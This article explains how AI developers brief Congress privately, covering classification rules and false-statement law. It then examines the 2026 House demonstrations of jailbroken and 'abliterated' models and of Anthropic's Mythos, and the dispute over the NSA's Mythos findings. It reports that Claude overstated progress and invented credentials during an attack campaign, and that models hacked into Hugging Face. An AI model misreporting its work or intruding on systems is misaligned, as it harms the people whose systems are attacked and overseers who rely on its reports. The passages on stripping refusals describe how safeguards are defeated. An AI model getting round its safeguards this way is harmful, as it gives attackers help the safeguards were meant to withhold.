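# Classified and confidential briefings from AI developers to legislators

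## What private briefings to legislators are and what rules apply

In a private briefing, a company or government agency gives legislators or their staff information that it does not give the public. In the United States, the developers of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use these briefings to tell Congress about unreleased models, which they use or test internally but have not opened to the public. In 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee attended briefings and demonstrations, the National Security Agency (NSA) briefed senators on Anthropic's Mythos model, and OpenAI previewed its Astra model for senators.

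Legislators who must decide whether to regulate a model usually know far less about it than its developer does. The main reason to hold private briefings is to narrow this gap, but the gap is also the main reason to distrust them, because the developer decides how much to tell legislators.

### Forms of briefing

No statute defines a private briefing, and the word covers sessions with quite different rules.

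| Form | What happens | Who attends |
|---|---|---|
| Classified briefing | Speakers present information that the government has formally classified, in a secure room | Members, and staff with the right clearance |
| Closed committee session | A committee votes to shut the public out of a hearing, then questions witnesses | Committee members, and others whom the committee's rules admit |
| Confidential demonstration | A model performs tasks live; whoever runs the session picks the tasks | Anyone the host invites |
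| Staff briefing | Company employees or officials explain a subject to committee or personal staff | Staff, who need a clearance only for classified material |
| One-to-one meeting | An executive or lobbyist talks with a single member | The two of them and any aides |

The forms overlap in practice. A developer can give an unclassified demonstration in a secure room on Capitol Hill, since the room does not change the legal status of the information. The word "confidential" also has two meanings. It is the lowest of the government's three classification levels, below Secret and Top Secret, but a confidential briefing in the ordinary business sense involves no classified information, and only an agreement, trade-secret law or custom protects it.

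### Who can classify information

President Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, laid down the rules for most classification. The order was still the one in use when Congress's nonpartisan research staff updated the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) in May. Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold together:

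- The official has "original classification authority", which belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials whom the President designates, and people to whom they delegate it in writing.
- The United States government owns the information, controls it, or produced it (or someone produced it for the government).
- The information falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure relating to national security.
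- The official judges that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

A developer's own test results normally don't meet the ownership condition for classification. Suppose a company finds, on its own computers and at its own expense, that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks. The subject fits the categories, and publication might well do damage. But the company produced the finding for itself, and nobody there has authority to classify anything. If the NSA runs the same test on the same model, its officials can classify their results, even if the developer's matching results remain ordinary business secrets. A report that a developer hands over voluntarily is a harder case, because the agency controls its own copy and can classify the analysis its officials write from it, while the company still has the original.

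A government contractor that produces information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers nuclear weapons information, and the executive order on classification leaves it in force. The Act treats data on the design of atomic weapons as restricted from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. A developer that tests whether its model can help design a warhead may therefore generate restricted data without any official deciding to classify it.

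The order also bars officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment to a person or organization, or to restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about the need to classify information, they must leave it unclassified. A developer's wish to keep a result from its rivals therefore doesn't justify a classified session. As a result, a classified briefing about a model rests largely on information the government itself has found or taken control of, while a briefing on the developer's own results will usually be confidential but not classified.

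### Who may attend

*A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that members of Congress need no security clearance because their constitutional office gives them access to classified information. House members must first swear an oath, once per Congress, not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow. Senators swear no such oath, though their cleared staff sign nondisclosure agreements.

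Congressional staff have less access than members. According to the Congressional Research Service, each House member may have at most two cleared aides, who may not have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category for especially sensitive intelligence. A senator may also have two, plus a third if the senator serves on certain committees such as Armed Services, and party leaders can waive the limit. Committees have their own cleared staff, whom the chair selects. Neither chamber issues the clearances. ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) points out that this is constitutionally awkward, because executive agencies decide which congressional aides may see the information Congress needs to oversee those agencies.

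These limits can keep members from getting expert help with technical claims. A member may hear a classified claim about a model's hacking ability while the only aide who could judge whether the test was rigged waits outside, and the member cannot describe the claim to that aide afterwards. A confidential briefing on unclassified material has no such restriction, so the host can admit any expert the member wants to bring.

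Some classified matters do not reach most members either. The House intelligence committee can bar members who do not sit on it from its closed briefings, or admit them without staff or without permission to take notes. The executive branch may in certain situations report covert operations only to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in both chambers and the top two members of each intelligence committee. By custom it sometimes reports other very sensitive intelligence activities to just the four committee leaders, known as the "Four Corners". Special access programmes are classified defence programmes with extra limits on who may know of them. None of these procedures governs a company that wants to show its own unclassified product to three senators, so the company can choose which senators to brief.

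### How a briefing differs from a hearing

Hearings are public by default. Under the *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, a House committee can close one only by a record vote, in open session, with a majority of its members present, and only on listed grounds such as danger to national security. The Senate has also set conditions for closing a hearing, according to *Types of Committee Hearings*, a guide to both chambers. A chair can arrange a private briefing by invitation, without a vote.

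Briefings also lack other parts of the hearing procedure besides the vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* explains that witnesses at a House hearing submit written statements in advance and that the minority party may call its own witnesses. Each committee member gets five minutes with each witness. Another edition of the report adds that committees generally print the transcripts, though no rule requires it. A committee may put witnesses under oath. A briefing usually has no oath or transcript, and nobody has a right to bring in a second witness who disagrees.

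The lack of a transcript is probably a bigger problem than the lack of an oath. If a developer tells senators in March that a model cannot do something, and the model does it in June, a transcript would let anyone compare the claim with what happened. Without one, the comparison depends on the notes and memories of people who may remember the briefing differently. This is less of a problem in a closed committee session, which is still a hearing, because the committee ordinarily keeps a record that it can publish later.

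Congress can demand more than a briefing. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) covers hearings, depositions and subpoenas, and notes that its lessons generally apply to oversight of private companies as well as agencies. *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries*, by the lawyers Atkinson, Das and Favre (2026), explains that committee chairs can issue subpoenas, but ranking minority members and individual legislators must rely on voluntary cooperation. For most members, then, an invitation from a developer is the only way to see an unreleased model.

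### When a false statement to Congress is a crime

The main federal law against lying to the government is section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code. It carries up to five years in prison for most offences and, unlike perjury, requires no oath. To break it, a person must make the false statement knowingly and willfully, and the statement must be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision in question.

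Congress, however, deliberately left a large gap in how the law covers false statements made to it. In 1995 the Supreme Court held in *Hubbard v. United States* that section 1001 did not cover false statements to courts, and lower courts read the decision as excluding Congress as well. Congress restored only part of the coverage in 1996. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001* calls the result a "legislative function exception". Within the legislative branch, the section now applies only to administrative matters, such as payment claims and financial disclosure forms, and to "any investigation or review" under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress.

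The reasoning behind the exception bears directly on AI briefings. Reporting on an earlier draft of the bill, the House Judiciary Committee's *Government Accountability Act of 1996* (1996) warned that criminal penalties for every communication would discourage people from giving Congress information and so undermine its fact-gathering. In the floor debate (Congressional Record, 1996), Representative Bill McCollum said that a chair ordinarily initiates a "review", and that the term does not include "routine fact gathering or miscellaneous inquiries by committee or personal staff". Representative Mel Watt added that the exception would protect lobbyists too.

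Courts have read the exception strictly. In November 2001, weeks after real anthrax had reached the Senate, a Capitol Police officer named James Pickett left a pile of white powder and a joking note at a security post. A jury convicted him under section 1001, but the D.C. Circuit overturned the conviction in *United States of America v. James Joseph Pickett* (2004). Prosecutors had argued that the anthrax investigation was already under way. The court answered that the false statement must be made in an investigation or review, not merely while one is under way, even if it concerns the same subject.

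Section 1001 probably does not cover a false claim that an AI developer makes in a one-to-one meeting or in a demonstration the developer itself offered. It does cover a false claim to staff whom a chair has assigned to a formal investigation. Cases between these are uncertain, such as a session that a chair arranges as part of general oversight of AI security. A committee could remove the doubt by declaring in writing, before the session, that the briefing is part of an authorized review. Section 1001 has no comparable exception for statements to executive agencies, so a developer may face more legal risk for making a false claim to an agency's model testers than for making the same claim to a senator.

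Selective disclosure, in which true information misleads because other information is missing, is much harder to punish than a lie. Section 1001 also covers concealment, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), prosecutors must prove that the person had a legal duty to disclose the hidden fact. Putting the developer under oath would not help much, because testimony that is literally true is not perjury, however deceptive. A developer that shows senators nine tests its model passed and does not mention the tenth has in most circumstances committed no crime. The obstruction statute comes closest to covering such omissions. It punishes people who corruptly impede a congressional inquiry, and the 1996 law defined "corruptly" to include making a misleading statement or withholding information with an improper purpose. But prosecutors would still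 have to show that there was an inquiry and that the developer had an improper purpose.

### Secrecy, records and lobbying reports

The Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution shields members of Congress from lawsuits and prosecution over their legislative acts. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court applied it to Senator Mike Gravel, who had read from the classified Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting, and to an aide who had helped him. A senator could therefore repeat a developer's secrets on the Senate floor and face at most discipline from the Senate. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Court declined to extend the protection to newsletters and press releases. The clause does not protect the developer's own statements.

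Developers take some risk when they brief Congress. Atkinson and colleagues advise companies that there is no sure way to keep sensitive information confidential once Congress has it. They suggest using nondisclosure agreements, though they caution that risks remain, and letting a few people view material without giving them copies. A live demonstration fits this advice because legislators leave with nothing on paper, but they then have little to give an independent expert afterwards.

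The public has few ways to find out what happened in a private briefing. The Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request federal records, applies to executive agencies and not to Congress, so a journalist cannot use it to get a senator's notes or a committee's copy of a developer's slides. If an agency took part, its notes are agency records, but the Act's exemptions for classified information and trade secrets will often cover them. Those exemptions do not entitle the agency to withhold the same records from Congress. However, the Justice Department holds that agencies need to accommodate only requests from committees, subcommittees and chairs with oversight authority, which again leaves ordinary members with less access.

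Lobbying reports add little information about private briefings. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies with registered lobbyists file quarterly reports that list their spending, the general issues and specific bills they lobbied on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. The companies do not have to name the legislators they met, give dates, or describe what they said or showed. A chief executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time for the company on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist, so the only record of an executive's visit to a senator may be an entry reading "U.S. Senate".

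### Earlier briefings, 2023 to 2025

Congress held its first classified briefing on AI for all senators on July 11, 2023. It was the second of three sessions announced by the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, with senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing* describes the first as covering the current state of AI and the third as covering where federal researchers and developers expected it to go. Reuters' *US senators to get classified White House AI briefing Tuesday* listed the briefers for the classified session in advance. All were government officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Kathleen Hicks. Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says* reported that about 70 senators came. The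 Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing* reported that they left more worried about the risks but without a clear legislative plan. The session shows that a classified briefing can change how seriously legislators take a subject, but it is weak evidence that such briefings change what legislators do.

Developers took part between September and December 2023, when Schumer and the same three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums" closed to the press and the public. The guests at the opening session included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, along with labor and civil rights leaders. More than 60 senators attended, but they had to submit questions in writing rather than ask the guests directly. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that technology billionaires were lobbying Congress behind closed doors without having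 to answer questions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, made a similar complaint, asking why Congress would invite the largest companies to advise it and then shut the public out.

The forums were more open than these objections suggest. Schumer's office published written statements from participants, and the four senators issued a policy roadmap in May 2024. Still, readers could not trace the roadmap's recommendations to the discussions, and a coalition of civil society groups published a "shadow report" arguing that the roadmap favored industry. Warren's complaint about questions is stronger than the general complaint about secrecy, because a closed session in which senators cross-examine an executive could be more demanding than an open one in which they listen.

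In January 2025, OpenAI privately showed its research tool, deep research, to lawmakers and other officials in Washington a few days before releasing it on February 2, The New York Times reported. That left the officials too little time to act on what they saw. Meanwhile, the public had heard rumors but had no facts to judge them by. Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen had reported in Axios on January 19 that Altman would give US government officials a closed-door briefing on January 30, and linked it to expectations of a breakthrough in AI agents with "Ph.D.-level" skill. Speculation spread so fast that Altman told followers online the next day to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

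### The case for private briefings

The best argument for private briefings is that they let legislators examine evidence that would be dangerous to make public. Suppose an unreleased model can find unknown flaws in the software that banks and hospitals run. To prove this in an open hearing, the developer would have to reveal flaws that the owners have not yet fixed, and attackers could exploit them. If the developer left them out, the public would have no way to judge the claim.

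Private briefings can also give legislators time to prepare. Legislation and budgets take months, while a new model can reach millions of users on the day of its release. Legislators who learn of a capability beforehand can ask agencies whether they are ready, or ask the developer to delay. They can also hold a better public hearing later, because they will know which questions the developer will find awkward. Executives may speak more freely about doubts and failed tests when no competitor, investor or plaintiff's lawyer is listening. Congress accepted a version of this argument in 1996, when it chose to tolerate some false statements so that information would flow more freely.

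Defenders can also argue that the realistic alternative to a private briefing is often no briefing. No federal statute requires a developer to tell Congress about an unreleased model, so a rule that every such conversation be public might lead to fewer conversations. A confidential briefing also does not bind legislators the way a classified one does. Unless they have agreed to keep quiet, they may say publicly that what they saw alarmed them, and even an agreement would be hard to enforce against a speech on the House or Senate floor.

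How far the case for confidentiality extends depends on whether the dangerous details can be separated from the rest. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw plainly need protection. The need is much less obvious for the date of the briefing, the names of those present, the number of tests the model failed, or the developer's general conclusion about risk. Under Executive Order 13526, when only a small part of a document is classified, officials should whenever practicable move that part into a classified addendum and leave the rest open. A committee is free to ask a developer to do the same with its slides.

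## Briefings and demonstrations for the House Homeland Security Committee in 2026

Between March and May 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee held several closed sessions on advanced AI, including one of the first live demonstrations of Anthropic's Mythos model to Congress. The committee oversees the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend power grids, water systems and federal networks against hackers. Mythos can find and exploit unknown software flaws, so Anthropic held it back from full public release in April.

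Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, chairs the committee, and Bennie Thompson of Mississippi is its senior Democrat. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, where Delia Ramirez of Illinois is the senior Democrat.

| Date | Presenters | Audience | Content | Who chose the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 18 | Jack Clark of Anthropic | Members of both parties | Discussion, including the company's dispute with the Pentagon | No reported demonstration |
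| April 22 | A Homeland Security Department research center | Open to all House members, with staff | "Jailbroken" models answering questions about attacks | Members asked their own questions; the center chose the models |
| April 23 | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Committee staff | New models with hacking skills; Chinese copying of US models | No reported demonstration |
| May 13 | Anthropic | Committee members and staff | Mythos finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic, by Garbarino's account |

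### From a public invitation to a closed meeting

In November 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify at a December 17 hearing about a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack* (2025) reported that the committee also invited the chief executives of Google Cloud and of Quantum Xchange, a security company. Of the three, only Eddy Zervigon of Quantum Xchange is listed as a witness in the House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026). Anthropic's witness was Logan Graham, who heads its frontier red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

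Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, met privately with committee members of both parties on March 18. People familiar with the meeting told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that it only briefly covered the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted some uses of Claude. The newsletter does not mention Mythos, which Anthropic announced the following month.

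### The jailbroken models of April 22

The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a Department of Homeland Security research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, ran the April demonstration with the House Homeland Security Committee. Politico reported on it the same day, and the committee reprinted the article as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

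A jailbroken model answers requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Some users jailbreak a model by disguising the request, for example in dense academic language. NCITE also showed lawmakers "abliterated" models, in which someone has disabled the refusal mechanism itself. Abliteration requires access to the model's parameters, so it works on models that anyone can download but not on Claude or ChatGPT, which people use through the companies' servers. According to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the tool Heretic can abliterate a model in a few minutes with two lines of instructions.

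Members tried the models themselves. *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks* (Battafarano) describes researchers and students leading the demonstrations. Photographs from NCITE (2026) show student researchers at laptops with Representatives Gabe Evans and Matt Van Epps. Evans said afterward that the models had answered a question about how to make a nuclear bomb. Garbarino asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress, and said it suggested ways to find the person and the best places to act in under three seconds.

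Neither remark shows that the instructions would have worked. The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the plutonium or enriched uranium. A fluent answer can also be wrong, or repeat what a search engine would have found. The speed of the answer is also weak evidence of danger, since models answer harmless questions just as fast.

NCITE had prepared a comparison that was better evidence. Its researchers asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on the celebrations in Washington for the country's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, while the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. If the two models were otherwise alike, this shows that safeguards limit what a user can get. The comparison does not measure how much the instructions would help an attacker who already had internet access.

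NCITE hid the names of the models, which came from both American and foreign developers. This avoided advertising them to people with bad intentions. But without the names, lawmakers could not tell whether they were looking at strong recent models or weak old ones, and could not ask the developers for a response.

The session was closed, but NCITE gave reporters its research during the briefing, and members spoke to them afterward. The committee called the event bipartisan, though every member Politico quoted was a Republican. Several of them wanted rules after the session. August Pfluger of Texas said that "guardrails need to be attached", and Ogles said Congress was "light years behind". NCITE (2026) described another demonstration for members and staff in early September, ahead of the anniversary of the 9/11 attacks.

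### The staff briefings of April 23

The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic separately briefed the committee's staff on their new models' hacking capabilities and what these meant for infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* first reported the briefings. At the time, Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. Both companies were also working to get federal agencies access to the models.

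A committee aide told Axios that the two briefings were classified. The word does not appear in the company statements Axios quoted, and officials cannot normally classify a company's own test results, so the aide may have used "classified" loosely to mean closed. However, the aide also said the briefings touched on a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an "industrial scale", and intelligence behind that accusation could have been classified.

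OpenAI said the briefing was one of several it had held that week with House and Senate committees, in addition to one with the White House. Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff on what its models could do. Garbarino said such meetings helped ensure that "Congress is asking the right questions". Axios did not report test results from either session, so outsiders cannot compare what the companies told staff with what their models later did.

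### The Mythos demonstration of May 13

Anthropic demonstrated Mythos for the committee three weeks later. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a report in The Hill that Graham led the session with Josh Tilstra, from the company's national security policy team. Thompson and Ogles told CyberScoop that they had been unable to attend, and Ramirez's office said the same of her, so the session took place without the committee's top Democrat or either leader of its cybersecurity subcommittee. Staff were due to give Ramirez a summary.

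An aide who attended gave Government Executive a general description of the demonstration, saying that members saw the model identify software flaws and reason through them (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*). Garbarino gave a fuller account in June at an event held by the news outlet Punchbowl. He said Anthropic's staff told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty the accounts, "and it then went and did it". The model could also find and repair the weakness.

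The bank was presumably a mock-up, since emptying real accounts would be a crime, but Garbarino did not say so. He also did not say how long the attack took, whether earlier attempts had failed, or whether anyone was defending the system. How much the result means for real banks depends on these details, because a mock bank with one known flaw and nobody watching would be a far easier target than a real one with a security team.

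Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, had already offered some support for the general claim at a public hearing on June 4. He said some of the world's largest financial institutions had recently told him Mythos had found thousands of flaws they had not known about. Their account is more independent than Anthropic's because they used the model but did not develop it. But Magaziner did not name them, citing confidentiality, so the public cannot check this evidence either.

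Members asked in the May session about preserving the American lead in computing power, keeping advanced chips from China, and protecting water systems and local governments. They also asked which federal agencies were using Mythos and whether the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was hindering its use. The NSA was already using the model, but CISA, which the committee oversees, reportedly lacked full access and so could give members little independent assessment from its own experience.

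Committee Democrats then asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic. CyberScoop reported the request without giving a reason, but the questions about federal use suggest that the Democrats wanted details of how the NSA was using Mythos, or of flaws it had found in government networks. Those details would probably be classified, so a company employee could not discuss them in an ordinary meeting, though Anthropic could describe its own tests there. Thompson and Ramirez had also missed the demonstration, but a repeat would not have needed to be classified. The committee's late-June summary of its AI work lists no classified briefing with Anthropic. The summary also omits the April 23 staff briefings, so the classified briefing may still have taken place.

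### What a live demonstration can establish

A live demonstration is good evidence that a model can do something at least once under the conditions shown. A member who doubted that AI could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish had much less reason to doubt it after watching Mythos do it. A written report from the company would have been easier to dismiss.

The demonstration is much weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds. If a model completes 5 percent of tasks of a certain kind and a presenter tries 20 of them beforehand, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The presenter can then rehearse that task and perform it for an audience, which would see the same thing from a model that completes every task. Nothing in the accounts of May 13 suggests that Anthropic did this, but members could not rule it out from a single demonstration.

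Anthropic's written account of the Chinese espionage campaign was more informative in this respect. As the committee noted in its letter to Amodei, the company reported that Claude had sometimes overstated its progress and made up credentials and findings. An attacker has to catch and correct such errors, so any estimate of the threat should account for them, but a presenter who chooses the task for a demonstration can avoid showing them.

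The cybersecurity subcommittee's public hearing on June 4 supplied some of the context that a demonstration lacks. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, testified that the latest models' hacking skills matched forecasts made more than a year earlier and were not a sudden jump, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). Members who watch only one model cannot see whether progress was gradual. Running an older model against the same bank would have shown them how much had changed.

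Jack Cable, the chief executive of the security company Corridor, testified that owners had fixed only 6 percent, or about 90, of the 1,500 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed through Mythos. Garbarino had seen the model find a flaw and repair it in one sitting. In practice, repairs take much longer because software maintainers have to check a patch, make sure it breaks nothing else and get users to install it. A demonstration that ends with a successful repair can therefore make defense look easier than it is.

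Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google who tracks hackers, said that criminals did not need the newest models. Her team had seen a criminal use an existing model, with software built around it, to write a working attack. The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) also quotes Joyce on underground sellers who offer jailbreaks for as little as $99 a month. If she is right, withholding Mythos from the public improves safety less than the May demonstration might suggest.

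These witnesses had interests too. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all belong to Meserole's organization, Joyce works for one of Anthropic's competitors, and Cable sells security software. But they testified under oath and in public, so anyone who disputes the 6 percent figure can look up exactly what Cable said. They also appeared alongside a critic of the government's use of AI, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) lists him as the Democratic witness.

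The April and May demonstrations had nearly opposite strengths. In April, members put their own questions to NCITE's models, which made it hard for the presenters to show only prepared successes. But no one in the room could easily tell whether the answers were any good, since testing bomb instructions is neither legal nor safe. In May, Anthropic chose the task, but anyone could see whether the accounts were empty. In an ideal session, members or a technical aide would have chosen the target, and anyone could have checked the outcome.

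The hosts also had different interests. NCITE does not sell AI models, but as a center that studies terrorism, it has a reason to present the threat as serious. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon and wanted agencies to use its models. The lessons participants drew matched these interests. After the April session, members talked about guardrails, while the aide who described the May session said it showed that federal agencies urgently needed access to the most advanced American models. The demonstrations may not have caused this difference, since the committee's Republican leaders were already worried about competition with China.

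Groups other than AI developers can also give legislators demonstrations. CivAI, a nonprofit, has demonstrated AI's dangers to a working group of state lawmakers and to Commerce Department staff, according to Pluribus News. But outside groups can demonstrate only the models they have access to, which usually excludes unreleased ones.

### How retellings mixed the two demonstrations

By late June, some coverage had merged the April and May sessions. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) relied on a Punchbowl report that "one unspecified model" had taken 30 seconds to produce a plan for kidnapping a lawmaker. Raw Story quoted those words but said Anthropic had demonstrated both the plan and the attack on the bank.

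The plan almost certainly came from the NCITE session, where Garbarino had described asking an unnamed model the same question. No account from anyone who attended the May session mentions kidnapping. The reported time also grew from "under three seconds" to 30 seconds. Without a transcript, readers cannot tell whether Garbarino remembered it differently or a reporter misheard him.

A model with its safeguards removed produced the plan, and people can already download such models. Readers who mistakenly believe that Mythos produced it may conclude that restricting Mythos would deal with the danger. The Commerce Department had placed export controls on Mythos by then, according to a report posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

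The OECD's *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, contains an AI-generated summary of the April session. Anyone who tallies the monitor's entries without reading them could count a staged demonstration as a case of real harm.

Raw Story also quotes Garbarino as telling Punchbowl that "95% of my colleagues don't understand what the hell's going on". The remark, whose figure is an offhand guess, fits awkwardly with his claim at the Punchbowl event that anyone who watched the demonstration would understand very clearly the need to act soon. A demonstration can persuade people that a problem is urgent without showing them how to judge which response would help.

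### Access to models and public testimony

Garbarino concluded that defenders need access to models like Mythos before attackers strike. He supported testing and guardrails, and opposed slowing development. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that provided for voluntary early government access to advanced models, and Garbarino welcomed CISA's inclusion in it. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ogles promised that CISA's use of this access would be "a central oversight question". The May demonstration may have strengthened their interest in this access, but no direct evidence shows that it influenced the order, which the administration was already drafting.

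The clearest public result was the June 4 hearing. Ogles told CyberScoop in May that he planned a hearing related to Mythos, and in *House panel poised to hold hearing centered on AI impact on cyber*, CyberScoop described the June hearing as capping a series of closed-door meetings. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sent a witness. Graham testified publicly in December 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos, but he returned in May to demonstrate the model in a closed session.

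This sequence lends some support to the charge that closed meetings with company leaders replaced public testimony by them. Axios, citing The Washington Post, reported in April that Garbarino was hosting private roundtables with technology and AI executives. As chair, he could have subpoenaed Amodei to testify in public. But the committee did invite Amodei to a hearing first, and it accepted a witness who probably knew more than he did about how the models behave in tests.

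Garbarino argued that the closed roundtables produced better discussions. He said at the Punchbowl event that they "have not been open hearings", and he called them "amazing" and praised the participation from both parties. The topics included water utilities and power plants whose systems might have flaws that nobody can fix. There is a good case for keeping those flaws private, but it does not cover a chief executive's views on regulation or how a company decides whether to release a model.

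Some Democrats wanted those answers in public. Nineteen House members led by Ramirez and Greg Casar of Texas asked the Speaker on August 10 to arrange open hearings with Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, MeriTalk reported. They were reacting to security incidents involving the two companies' models. In one, models from both companies hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI software, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

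Ogles's subcommittee has scheduled another public hearing for December 10. The four witnesses named in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* come from two security companies, a trade coalition and the AI Now Institute, a research group. None works for a developer of the most advanced models. Democrats on the House Oversight Committee promised on December 2 to open investigations of AI companies in January. Section 1001 would cover false statements by executives to committee staff in those investigations.

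## What senators learned from the NSA about Mythos

In the spring of 2026, General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, briefed the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee on Mythos. They were its Republican chairman, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, and its Democratic vice chairman, Mark Warner of Virginia. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, and Rudd also heads Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Government Executive reported that by mid-May Warner had told Politico about the briefing but given no details. In June Warner described one finding in public, and an anonymous official then disputed it. They disagreed about whether Mythos had broken into classified systems or had only found weaknesses in them.

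### The NSA's access to Mythos

The NSA had itself used the model, despite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19 that the agency was using Mythos Preview, the version announced on April 7. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the model's speed at finding flaws reportedly impressed the agency in early trials.

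Some of this work went through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. CISA was not one of them. A second *Scoop* from Axios (2026) reported on April 21 that Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities, but the briefing gave the agency no way to check them.

### Warner's statement and the correction

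At an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, Warner said the head of the NSA and Cyber Command had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. The committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, one from a trade association and three from research organizations. Nobody from the NSA or Anthropic was there to confirm or correct the remark.

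Warner was arguing that the government should require developers to have their models tested before release. Virtual Uncle's unsigned blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of the quotation, in which Warner thanks God that the developer was Anthropic and warns against relying on voluntary testing by "a less ethical CEO".

The Economist quoted the remark on June 14. The remark spread on social media a week later, where users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, who wrote the article, responded that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally, since the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and that he should have added caveats. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos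 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) describes a later post in which Joshi said a US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd and that the work was red-teaming, in which authorized testers attack their own organization's systems to find weaknesses.

On June 23, a US official gave a fuller account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

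| | Warner, June 11 | Official, June 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A named senator recalling what Rudd told him | An official speaking anonymously |
| What Mythos did | Broke into systems | Identified vulnerabilities |
| How widely | Almost all classified systems | "Certain" vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems |
| How fast | Within hours | Within hours to find them; no time given for exploiting them |
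| Who ran the test | Not stated | Intelligence agencies, together with Anthropic |

The official's account does not fully contradict Warner's. The official said finding vulnerabilities within hours did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. This leaves open whether Mythos exploited them the next day, tried and failed, or never tried because the testers did not ask it to.

There is also little evidence for the correction. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the Associated Press account relies on one unnamed official. Joshi's source may have been the same person, in which case the two reports do not corroborate each other. Neither the Associated Press nor Defense One quotes Cotton, who could have said which version was closer to what Rudd told the senators.

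If there was a misunderstanding, it could easily have happened in conversation. Security professionals sometimes say they "broke into" a system when they have only found a workable route into it during a test. An aide with technical training would probably have asked Rudd which he meant.

### What the difference means for policy

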